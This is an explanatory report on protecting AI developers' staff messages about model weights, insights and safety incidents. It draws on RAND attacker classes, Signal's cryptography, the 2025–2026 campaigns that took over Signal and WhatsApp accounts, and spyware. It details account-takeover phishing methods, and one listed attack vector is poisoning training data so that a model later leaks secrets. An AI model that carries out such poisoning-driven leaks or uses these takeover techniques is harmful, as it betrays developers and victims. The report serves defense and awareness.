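# Communications security for AI developers' staff: protecting messages about model weights and safety incidents

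## What do AI developers' staff need to protect, and from whom?

Communications security means keeping messages, and the records of who wrote to whom, away from people who have no right to them. Staff at companies that build large AI models write to each other about how the company guards its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run the model), about training techniques that rivals lack, and about failures of models or their safeguards. Spies, thieves and competitors want to read some of these messages. So do courts, regulators and journalists, who often have good reason to.

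In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). On October 13, 2026 the department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that his attorney called the allegations out of character and noted that the charge is for illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government.

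Deciding what to do about such risks starts with a threat model, which states what someone wants to protect, from whom, against which methods, and how much of a burden they will accept to do so. The first three parts appear in *Threat model*, a glossary entry by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends digital privacy. People tend to leave out the burden, but it is the reason for having a threat model, since protecting everything from everyone is "impractical and exhausting," according to EFF's *Your Security Plan*. At an AI company, the burden is mostly slower research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, describes what it would probably take to protect a given piece of know-how from a given class of attacker, but each company must judge whether the know-how is worth the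 trouble.

A threat model can cover a single conversation. For example, a researcher might want to protect a training recipe from a rival company that could steal a colleague's password, and might accept not posting the recipe where other teams can read it. If the information, the adversary, the method of attack or the acceptable inconvenience changes, the sensible precautions change too.

### Five kinds of sensitive information

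Staff need to protect roughly five kinds of conversation: where the weights are and how the company guards them, unpatched weaknesses, algorithmic insights, results on dangerous capabilities, and details of safety incidents. These differ in who gains from them, how fast they lose value and who has a legitimate claim to see them. RAND has studied weights and insights at length. There is much less evidence on capability results and incidents, so the judgments about them rest more on inference.

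A message about where a model's weights are stored, or who can access them, can help a thief steal something very valuable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). States and rival companies gain most because they have that computing power. The message becomes outdated whenever the company moves the weights or changes the controls, so it probably stays useful for months. The engineers who run and defend the systems need the details. Policymakers have a narrower claim to them. RAND accepted that companies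 cannot responsibly publish their security plans, but argued that outsiders must be able to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security.

Unpatched weaknesses are useful to the widest range of attackers, since exploiting a known hole takes far less skill than finding one. They lose most of their value once the fix is installed everywhere, but that is hard to achieve, and out-of-date software remains one of the most common ways in for attackers of every level, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted. A zero-day, a weakness that the software's maker does not know about, can stay useful much longer. They quoted market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND estimate that an average of 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its public disclosure by someone else. So a flaw in a company's repair queue should be worth little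 to attackers within weeks, if the company does repair it, but a flaw that someone mentions in chat and then forgets may stay valuable for years. The people who need to know about a flaw are those who will fix it, including an outside vendor if the flaw is in the vendor's product.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that AI secrets are quicker to exploit than chip designs because code needs no factory. That is true for a rival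 laboratory with a data center, but a lone thief would have to find a buyer. Insights vary more in shelf life than anything else staff need to protect: some give an edge for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better method replaces them and how soon somebody else has the same idea. Lessons from failed experiments also count as insights, because they save a competitor the expense of trying what does not work. Colleagues whose work depends on an insight have the clearest claim to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately took no side on whether the wider research community also has a claim.

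Rivals can also get some of this know-how without reading staff messages. In September 2026 three US agencies, CISA, the NSA and the FBI, accused six Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies counted billions of tokens extracted through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Careful messaging does not prevent distillation, and a threat model for staff communications should not claim that it does.

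Results on dangerous capabilities come from tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. A leaked score would tell a criminal which model to try, but little else of use. Leaking the method that drew out the capability is more dangerous. Prompting and fine-tuning techniques are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues singled them out as a way for small teams to get more out of publicly available models. A method also keeps working until the developer blocks it, which nobody can do on a model that anyone can download, whereas a score is outdated once the next model arrives. Board members, regulators and outside evaluators have a strong claim to see test results. Several developers have published policies that tie their safety measures to what their models can do, so these people need the results to check which promises apply and whether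 the company kept them.

A safety incident is an event in which a model or its safeguards caused, or could have caused, serious harm, though legal definitions differ. Messages about an incident tend to include other sensitive information, such as a vulnerability that is still open, the location of logs, or a newly discovered capability of the model. An intruder gains most from reading them in the first days, when he can also learn what the responders have noticed. After the repair, the messages lose most of their technical value, but their legal and public importance may grow. For example, a year-old message in which an engineer warned her manager could decide a lawsuit, even though it is useless to a hacker. Regulators, courts and people who were harmed may all have a claim to it.

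A detailed complaint about security would also help an intruder choose where to look, but a company's board needs to read it. Five people told The Indian Express that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about lax controls with company leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

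### Why size matters

RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. One terabyte is as much data as 500 million messages of 2,000 characters each, and takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. This size makes weights easier to protect, because a company can keep them on a few servers, cap the rate at which data leaves those servers, and look for large transfers.

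None of this protects an insight that fits in a paragraph, or a sentence identifying a server that is missing an update. The amount of data is too small to stand out, and a person can simply remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models. Participants in their workshop thought the idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call. OpenAI seems to recognize this kind of risk. Its staff have been advised to wipe whiteboards after meetings and to use privacy screens on laptops and phones on public transport, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

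A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to memorize than a smaller insight and easier to detect when someone copies it out of the company. But staff have usually also described the pipeline in a design document, a slide deck and a summary in a chat message, and the summary may be all that a competent rival needs.

### The path of one message

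Such a summary can be exposed in workplace chat and on employees' laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagined a company in which a researcher, Dr. Chen, asks a colleague on Slack about a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

A message's content is the information written in it, such as a training recipe. Everything else about the message is metadata, including who posted it, in which channel, at what time, and how long it was. Metadata alone can reveal a lot. For example, a burst of messages at 3 a.m. between the head of security and the company's lawyers suggests an incident, even to someone who can't read them.

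The colleague's laptop is an endpoint, a device on which people write or read messages, and the text there is unencrypted. The laptop encrypts the message before sending it to the chat company's servers. This is encryption in transit, and it means that someone tapping the office Wi-Fi sees only scrambled data. The server decrypts the message, keeps a copy that the chat company's systems can read, and encrypts the message again to send it to each reader. Encryption in transit therefore doesn't protect the server's copy from the chat company, from anyone who breaks into it, or from an administrator or court with the power to demand the copy.

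End-to-end encryption closes that gap because only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the service relays messages it cannot read. The service still sees some metadata, since it has to know where and when to deliver each message. The text is also readable on every device that receives it. In Dr. Chen's case, that means dozens of laptops and phones, and a thief needs only one of them, or one employee's password. In a second version of the story, the company encrypts and logs its chat properly but lets any employee open any team's repository, so a thief with a single stolen login can still get the recipe. The company lacks compartmentalization, which limits each person's access to the information their work requires, and no form of encryption in transit can replace it.

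### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to specify potential attackers. Each class describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it. The 2026 study reused the classes unchanged.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
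| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access instead of resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications networks | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
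| OC5 | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states |

The figures are rough upper bounds on a continuous scale, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. The classes describe operations rather than the organizations that run them. Experienced hackers who launch the same untargeted attack on thousands of companies are running an OC1 operation, and the strongest states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. For a member of staff, whether a foreign intelligence service would spend a year and $10 million to read her messages matters more than whether it could.

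RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. An insider is a person with legitimate access who discloses or misuses information, deliberately or by accident. Insiders may have no budget and no hacking skill, but their access makes up for the lack of ten professionals and a million dollars. At OpenAI, five people familiar with its practices told The Indian Express, anybody who could open the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

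Because the grouping places insiders in OC3, a company that defends itself only up to OC2 has left them out of its threat model, though RAND called them one of the biggest risks at that level. An insider can also be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, since an intelligence service can train a candidate for years before he applies for the job.

### What the RAND studies found

The 2024 study draws on published accounts of real attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen credentials to armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score reflects the rough likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology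 company with ordinary security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps are needed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the companion study on July 20, 2026. They consulted 20 experts around a workshop held in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by worksheet, and interviewed eight experts at more length. The participants marked each vector as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined marks to the five-point scale. The result is 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and they are new mainly because people can communicate an insight in ways that they cannot communicate a file of weights:

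- drawing information out of staff in conversation;
- the knowledge that former employees carry away;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hidden microphones and cameras inside it;
- reading over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

The researchers describe 38 of the 44 vectors as inherited from the 2024 list, but the two lists do not match exactly. Password cracking and distillation had separate entries in 2024 but not in 2026, while seduction and leakage through AI coding assistants were added without being marked as new. Some of these may be older entries that the researchers split or merged. The totals are best treated as a measure of how varied the threats are, and defenders should not read much into the difference between them.

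The most important finding for ordinary staff is that the experts judged several routes feasible even for the weakest attackers (OC1, one person with a few days and $1,000): social engineering (tricking someone into giving access), exposed credentials, former employees, badly configured systems and compromised software components. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes succeed mainly because of the defender's human and procedural failures, so the attacker needs little skill. Workshop participants also ranked human intelligence, the recruiting or manipulating of people, as the most serious category overall. Only three of the 20 listed it as their own field, so the ranking does not simply reflect specialists favoring their own field.

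This evidence is expert judgment from a small sample. Only one participant listed AI research as their expertise and only one listed AI safety, which is few for a study of how AI researchers share ideas. Readers also cannot check the individual ratings, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores covers compartmentalization and contains no scores. The claim about OC1 is still probably the best supported. Experts in the 2024 study agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, and more about digital attacks than about physical or human ones. By that standard, the case for exposed credentials is stronger than the case for former employees.

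Neither study measured how often any of these attacks happens. The closest figure in the 2026 report comes from a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment, in which hired testers visited 46 companies and captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts, but that is the success rate of staged attempts. Counting real cases would not show how often attacks happen either, because victims may take years to discover the most capable intruders, if they ever do. RAND warned that a count of detected attacks would understate the advanced ones.

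A low-effort attack that is unlikely to work for any single amateur can be almost certain to succeed at least once against a company that hundreds of amateurs target. Suppose, for illustration, that each phishing attempt has a 2 percent chance of working and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of fifty works is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

### Adversaries outside the ladder

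RAND's classes cover people who take information without authorization. They leave out several parties who may read staff messages because they are authorized to or can compel access.

Litigants are the clearest example of an adversary missing from the table. Mint reported that OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and that Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim. In such disputes, each side can ask the court for the other's internal messages. A small firm with a good lawyer might see more of a company's chat history than an OC3 criminal group could steal. Regulators can have similar powers to demand incident records. Journalists can't compel anyone to hand over messages, but someone who has them may decide to share them.

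RAND acknowledged that it also left out the home government. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect itself than the analysis implies if its own country's intelligence services were willing to operate against it at home.

Staff may also need to protect their messages from their employer. Advice for the general public has long treated employers as possible adversaries. EFF (2015), in a handout for beginners, listed the reader's boss and government alongside hackers, and EFF's *About Surveillance Self-Defense* includes "prying employers" among the people to protect data from. The RAND studies take the company's perspective because companies are their audience. Their benchmarks include protection for whistleblowers, but they also call for monitoring staff behavior and, at the higher levels, reviewing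 what staff publish. A manager hunting for a journalist's source could use the same tools.

A company and its employee can each honestly name the other as an adversary in a threat model for the same message. The company may see a researcher who passes an incident log to an outsider as an OC3 insider. The researcher, who may believe that the law protects the report, sees the company as the adversary. The company needs no exploit to read the researcher's messages, because it administers the chat accounts, manages the laptop and can search both.

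## What does end-to-end encryption protect, and how are encrypted accounts taken over?

A researcher who does not want her employer or its chat vendor to read a message can send it through Signal, a free, end-to-end encrypted messaging app run by a US nonprofit. But the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that Russian intelligence services had got into thousands of accounts on messaging apps. The agencies said the attackers had tricked the account owners into letting them in and had not broken the apps' encryption.

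### How two phones agree on a key

Before Alice can send Bob an encrypted message, their phones need a secret that nobody else has. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) describes how Signal sets up this secret even if Bob's phone is switched off.

The method relies on pairs of keys. Each phone keeps a private key to itself and gives out a matching public key. If Alice's phone combines her private key with Bob's public key, it gets the same number that Bob's phone gets from his private key and her public one. Someone who has seen only the two public keys cannot feasibly work that number out. This is a Diffie-Hellman calculation, written DH below. Signal uses several of them:

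1. Bob's phone uploads a set of public keys to the server in advance. They include his long-term identity key, a "signed prekey" that his phone replaces every week or month or so, and a stock of one-time prekeys. His phone also uploads keys for a post-quantum method, meaning one that should withstand quantum computers.
2. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone fetches one bundle of these keys, and the server deletes the one-time keys it has handed out. Her phone checks that Bob's identity key signed the others, and stops if a signature is wrong.
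3. Her phone creates a fresh "ephemeral" key for this one exchange. It also creates a random secret, SS, that only Bob's post-quantum private key can unlock. Then it calculates the session key, SK:

```
DH1 = DH(Alice's identity key,  Bob's signed prekey)
DH2 = DH(Alice's ephemeral key, Bob's identity key)
DH3 = DH(Alice's ephemeral key, Bob's signed prekey)
DH4 = DH(Alice's ephemeral key, Bob's one-time prekey)
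SK  = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4 || SS)
```

4. Alice's phone sends her public keys, the locked secret and the first encrypted message. When Bob's phone comes online, it repeats the calculation from his side and arrives at the same SK.

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a key that looks random. The bars mean that the phone joins the inputs one after another. DH1 and DH2 use the identity keys, so they tie the session to these two people. The other inputs come from keys that the phones soon delete. If a one-time prekey was used, a thief who steals all of Bob's long-term keys next year still cannot reconstruct today's SK.

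The post-quantum secret protects against an adversary who records encrypted traffic now and hopes to decrypt it with a future quantum computer. This threat is remote for most messages about AI security, because details such as the location of a model's weights will be out of date long before then. It matters more for a message that could still embarrass or incriminate someone in fifteen years. Kret and Schmidt acknowledge that the proof of identity is not yet quantum-safe, so an attacker who already had a quantum computer could impersonate Alice or Bob.

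Researchers have used two automated proof tools to confirm that the design keeps messages secret and authenticates the participants, under stated assumptions. Kret and Schmidt say there is not yet a full proof that covers using the same identity key both to agree on secrets and to sign.

### A new key for every message

The phones do not go on using SK. They feed it into a second procedure, which Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt (2025), in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, describe. Each phone holds a "chain key", and for every message it calculates

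(next chain key, message key) = KDF(current chain key).

The message key encrypts one message, and the phone can then delete both that key and the old chain key. Because nobody can run the KDF backward, someone who steals today's chain key cannot decrypt messages they recorded yesterday. This property is called forward security.

With the chain alone, the thief could still run the KDF forward and decrypt every later message. To prevent this, the sender includes a new public key whenever the conversation changes direction. The phones use this key in a new Diffie-Hellman calculation and mix the result into the chain. Once Alice and Bob have each replied, the thief's stolen keys are useless unless he breaks in again. The November 2025 revision adds a post-quantum version of this step, which runs alongside the original. An attacker would have to defeat both, though the post-quantum version needs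 more messages to recover from a break-in.

These guarantees cover keys and intercepted traffic. They don't protect the readable text on Alice's screen, in Bob's message history or in a backup. They also don't shut out a device that Bob himself has added to his account, because the app treats it as another place where Bob reads his messages.

### Checking who is at the other end

Alice's phone gets Bob's keys from Signal's server, so she relies on the server to send the right ones. A malicious server could supply its own keys, read her messages and pass them on to Bob. To rule this out, Alice and Bob can compare fingerprints of their identity keys, which Signal displays as a "safety number", by reading them out or scanning a QR code. Kret and Schmidt warn that without this comparison, they have no cryptographic guarantee about whom they are talking to. If the fingerprints match, a malicious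 server can only block messages or withhold the one-time prekeys, which weakens the protection of the first messages.

When a contact's identity key changes, Signal puts a notice in the chat. Often the contact has just bought a new phone. *Numerous journalists targeted in attack via Signal Messenger*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, advised readers to ask the contact about it anyway, by phone or preferably by video, because someone who has taken over the account can also answer questions in the chat.

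A matching safety number shows that the account still uses the same identity key, but not who is holding the phone. The number also stays the same when someone links another device, because the new device receives the account's existing identity key. Someone else could therefore read messages between colleagues even after they have verified each other.

### What the server and the backup reveal

Because Signal's server holds messages until the recipient connects, its operator can see when an account receives them and roughly how long they are. The operator could also use the counters and keys attached to each message to tell which messages belong to the same conversation. Perrin and colleagues give an optional variant that encrypts these counters and keys too.

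A company may be able to observe much more than it keeps. When a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal in 2016, the organization could supply only the dates of an account's creation and last connection. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol for message content, but its owner, Meta, can supply more metadata. Under US court orders, WhatsApp has reported whom a user exchanges messages with. Apple has supplied logs showing that one person's device checked whether another person could receive iMessages, which suggests contact but doesn't prove that a conversation followed. For a researcher talking to a journalist, the difference in what these companies can disclose may matter more than the strength of the encryption.

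Backups can completely undo the protection of message content. WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encrypted backups in 2021, but users must turn them on. With iMessage, Apple holds keys that can open a backup under iCloud's standard settings. In December 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that removes its access to those keys. Everyone in a conversation needs secure backup settings, because a colleague's poorly protected backup contains the same messages. Signal's backups are also optional, and the user keeps the recovery key that unlocks them. Signal therefore has nothing readable to hand over, but an attacker has a reason to ask the user for the key.

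### Three ways into the account

An attacker who wants to read encrypted messages can link their own device to the account, re-register the account on their phone, or obtain the backup recovery key. All three methods misuse features that people need to read messages on a laptop or move to a new phone. The methods differ in how much the attacker gets and how soon the victim finds out.

| Method | Past messages | New messages | Contacts | Would the victim notice? |
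|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking a device | Up to 45 days | Yes | Yes | Usually not at first; the account keeps working |
| Re-registering the account | None from before the takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes, because she loses access, though she may mistake the reason |
| Stealing the recovery key | Whatever the backup contains | If he also takes over the account | At least the people in the saved chats | Possibly not, until he takes over the account |

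To link a laptop to her account, a user scans a QR code with her phone and confirms. *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and federal cybersecurity office (BSI), describes attackers who contact a target under some pretext and get her to scan a code that links a device they control. They then receive her contact list, her new private and group messages, and the last 45 days of messages, and they can write in her name. A possible sign of this is that Signal marks messages as read before she has opened them.

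*Sensibilisierung bezüglich andauernder Phishing-Angriffe über Messenger-Dienste wie Signal* (Selen, 2026), a letter from the head of the BfV to members and staff of the German parliament, describes invitations to a new chat group sent from contacts' accounts that the attackers already controlled. The invitation led to an imitation of the Signal or WhatsApp website, where scanning a code or pressing a button linked the attackers' device to the recipient's account.

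Attackers can exploit re-registration because Signal has to let a person with a new phone recover her account. Signal texts a code to her number, and she enters it on the new phone. The attackers start this process, so the victim receives a real code from Signal. Posing as "Signal Support", they tell her that her data is in danger and ask for the code, and often for her PIN. According to Selen, the code alone is enough in many cases. The attackers then move the account to their own phone number.

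A victim will almost certainly notice that she has lost her account, but she may not understand why. BfV and BSI reported that the attacker, in the fake support chat, sometimes tells her to register again. If she does, her app works again and she may think the problem is over, while the attacker keeps reading her group chats through the old account.

Attackers who re-register an account probably can't see messages from before the takeover. In February, Germany's BfV and BSI stated that they get none. Selen's guide warned three months later that attackers can see "all messages", but this probably means all messages since the takeover. The February statement is more specific, and the guide also tells victims to assume that their messages have leaked from the moment of the takeover onward.

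An attacker who steals a recovery key can take over the account and read the user's older private and group messages saved in the backup, which re-registration does not provide. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) reproduces a fake security notice that walks the user through turning on backups, and a later message that asks her to paste the recovery key into the chat. People who have never made a backup are therefore also at risk, because attackers can talk them into making one.

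The stolen key still works even if she opens a new account with the same phone number. To disable it, she has to generate a new key in the app's settings, but the attackers will still have any backup they have already downloaded.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Attackers were using these methods before the official warnings. The Hacker News named three Russia-aligned groups, Star Blizzard, UNC5792 and UNC4221, that Microsoft and Google had linked to similar attacks early in 2025. In December 2025, the security company Gen Digital described criminals taking over WhatsApp accounts by linking devices, probably to commit fraud.

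BfV and BSI issued their joint warning on February 6, 2026. The campaign targeted senior people in politics, the military and diplomacy, as well as investigative journalists, in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. The agencies thought a state was probably behind it but did not name one. On March 9 the Dutch intelligence services attributed the campaign to Russian state hackers and confirmed that Dutch government employees were among the victims, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026). The FBI and CISA published their figure of thousands of compromised accounts worldwide later in March. In June they identified some of those responsible as officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and people working for Russia's military.

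The agencies differ on which method was most common. The Dutch services most often saw attackers pose as a Signal support chatbot to get codes. Lupa.cz reported that the Czech cybersecurity agency called device linking the primary method. The agencies may have seen different victims, or the attackers may have changed their approach. Selen wrote in May that the attackers had adapted their messages as soon as the first warnings became public, and that the campaign was still spreading. The June warning about recovery keys fits that pattern. Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, noted that both sample messages in that warning concerned Signal, although the agencies wrote about messaging apps in general.

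The widely repeated claim that the attackers had written to nearly 14,000 Signal accounts by January is based on a count of potential targets. The claim appears in the introduction to Reuter (2026), *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*, which explains the source further down. Security researchers at Amnesty International had found one of the attackers' tools and could see a database of potential victims' phone numbers. In January it held more than 13,700, the head of Amnesty's lab told the magazine Spiegel. The attackers may not have written to all of them, and only some of those people will have been fooled. Dividing the FBI's "thousands" by 13,700 would not give a success rate, because the FBI was describing a worldwide campaign by several groups at a later date.

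There are probably more victims than anyone has counted, because a linked device can go unnoticed for a long time. The University of Münster's *Warning about attacks using messaging services* (2026) reports that the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia assumed many cases had gone unreported and that attackers might still be reading messages in some groups.

None of these agencies named AI developers as targets. The closest published match is Verfassungsschutz Sachsen's *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsbranche als Zielfläche* (2026), in which Saxony's domestic intelligence office told businesses that the campaign also targeted companies and individuals in the security and defense industry. The omission of AI developers is little reassurance to their staff, because BfV and BSI stressed that the technique takes little skill and that ordinary criminals could use it too. An operation that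 needs only a phone number and a convincing message is within reach of OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker.

### What the defenses leave open

Signal offers a registration lock, which requires the PIN before anyone can register the number on another phone. It stops an attacker who has only the code from the text message. It fails if the victim also types her PIN into the chat, which is why the attackers ask for both. BfV and BSI advised that Signal's own PIN screen hides the digits behind dots or asterisks, so a request to send the PIN as readable text is a fraud. The lock doesn't prevent an attacker from linking a new device to the account, because the victim approves the device from her own phone, which is already registered.

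The main defense against linking is to open the list of linked devices in the app and remove any that look unfamiliar. Selen advised anyone in doubt to remove them all. Removing a device ends the attacker's access but does not recover what he has already copied. If a user checks the list once a week, a device that an attacker links just after her last check could collect the previous 45 days of messages and seven days of new ones, 52 days in all. With a monthly check, the total rises to about 75 days. An attacker who has re-registered the account or downloaded a backup would not need to appear on the victim's list.

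Setting messages to delete automatically after a fixed time would leave less history for an intruder to copy. The FBI and CISA recommended this, but told people with employer-issued devices to check first that record-retention rules and the law allow it.

In May 2026 Signal began warning users in the app that profile names are unverified, since anyone can set theirs to "Signal Support". Users who accept a message request from a stranger must also confirm a second time, after a reminder that Signal never asks for registration codes, PINs or recovery keys (Help Net Security, *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings*). These changes should make fake support accounts less convincing. They will probably do much less against an invitation from a colleague's hijacked account, because the victim has already accepted that contact and the profile name is correct.

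The warning also helps only if people are alert enough to think about it, and the Security Service of Ukraine noted that the fake support messages arrive in the early hours of the morning. The attackers exploit caution as much as carelessness, since a conscientious engineer who has just read about attacks on Signal may be quick to answer a message that offers to secure her account.

If a staff member has already given away a code or PIN, deleting the app won't help. Selen's guide tells people who still have access to delete the account, warn their contacts and start again with a new PIN. People who have lost access cannot regain control, so they have to ask Signal's real support team to delete the account. Their contacts should block the compromised account and have it removed from every group. Warnings should go by phone or email, because the attackers can read the compromised chats and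 reply in them.

Vice-admiral Peter Reesink, who directs the Dutch military intelligence service, said that nobody should use Signal or WhatsApp for "classified, confidential or sensitive information." Governments can follow that advice because they have dedicated systems for secrets. An AI company that moves a conversation from Signal to ordinary workplace chat gains control over accounts and devices but gives up end-to-end encryption. The move is an improvement if staff worry more about outsiders than about the chat vendor and their own employer.

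### Why group chats multiply the risk

One compromised member exposes everything that anyone posts in a group, however careful the others are. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated phishing attempts against one company. If each of *n* accounts independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

None of the agencies has published a real rate, so suppose for illustration that *p* is 1 percent. A group of eight then has about an 8 percent chance (1 − 0.99^8) of including a compromised account, and a group of forty has about a 33 percent chance. If training cuts the risk to 0.1 percent for twenty of the forty members and the rest stay at 1 percent, the group's risk is still about 20 percent.

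The assumption of independence is doubtful. According to Selen, the attackers use each victim's contacts to choose their next targets, and people in the same group chat are in each other's contacts. Group members also tend to share an employer, so a spy interested in one of them is likely to be interested in the rest. But if the employer has trained them well, they may all be harder to fool.

If each person's overall risk stayed fixed at 1 percent, the chance of at least one compromise would be below 33 percent when accounts tend to be compromised together. In the extreme case, where either all forty accounts are compromised or none are, it would be 1 percent. But the risk is unlikely to stay fixed once attackers are inside. Suppose they control one of the forty accounts, and a message from this trusted colleague has a 5 percent chance of fooling each of the other 39. The chance that they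 capture at least one more account is 1 − 0.95^39, or about 86 percent. The simple formula is therefore reasonable for the first break-in from outside, but a poor way to estimate how many accounts follow.

The Dutch services advised group members to check the member list for anyone who appears twice, under the same or a slightly different name, since this can mean that a victim has opened a new account while the attackers still hold the old one. The attackers sometimes rename a stolen account "Deleted account" so that people overlook it. Signal notifies the group when an account changes its name this way, but not when someone really deletes an account. Strangers can also get in through a leaked group link. If the administrator's account may be compromised, the Dutch services recommended leaving and starting a new group, because the administrator decides who gets removed.

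A smaller group needs less of this vigilance. Under the simple formula, cutting a chat from forty people to the eight who need it lowers the risk from 33 percent to 8 percent. To match that with all forty still in the group, each person would have to cut their own risk from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

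## What can an attacker learn from a compromised phone or laptop?

If one member of a chat limited to eight trusted people has spyware controlling her phone, the attacker can read whatever she can, despite the encryption. The spyware can also copy her saved messages, take screenshots, record what she types before the app encrypts it, and listen through the microphone.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists what the iPhone spyware GHOSTBLADE collected: iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram data, call logs, contacts, location history, screenshots, notes, calendars, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords. GHOSTBLADE also took the keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords and encryption keys. Signal is not on the list, but GHOSTSABER, which attackers installed using the same exploits, could upload all the files of any app its operator chose.

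Some other data on the device is as revealing as the messages. A calendar entry for an incident review with the company's lawyers shows that an incident occurred. A screenshot of a chat remains after the chat's timer deletes the original. The keychain may hold passwords to work systems that an attacker could not otherwise reach.

A work laptop probably holds fewer private conversations than a phone, but it gives an attacker more access. An engineer's laptop has source code, credentials for the company's servers, and session tokens, which keep a user logged in to websites. An attacker who copies a session token may not need the engineer's password. If she has linked the laptop to her Signal account, malware on it can also read her chats.

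### Four ways onto a device

An attacker can email malware to a target, attack her browser when she visits a web page, or use a zero-click exploit, which compromises a device without the user doing anything. An attacker can also take the device and copy its contents with forensic software.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the target does | Reach of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sent by email | An email account and existing malware | Opens an attachment | Anyone whose address he has |
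| Browser exploit kit | Working exploits, which are costly to develop but reusable | Visits a page on a vulnerable device | Every vulnerable visitor |
| Zero-click exploit | Usually the most expensive exploits | Nothing | Anyone whose number or account he knows, though each use risks exposing the exploit |
| Seizure and forensics | The device and forensic software | Loses possession of it | One device at a time |

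Malicious email is cheap enough for RAND's weaker classes of attacker, but spies use it too. In May 2024, a group that OpenAI suspects is based in China emailed some of the company's employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the attachment would have displayed a document full of plausible error messages while it installed SugarGh0st, a program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. *Security Brief*, by the email security company Proofpoint, described SugarGh0st as a customized version of an older, widely available program. SugarGh0st records keystrokes. The attackers sent it from a free email account.

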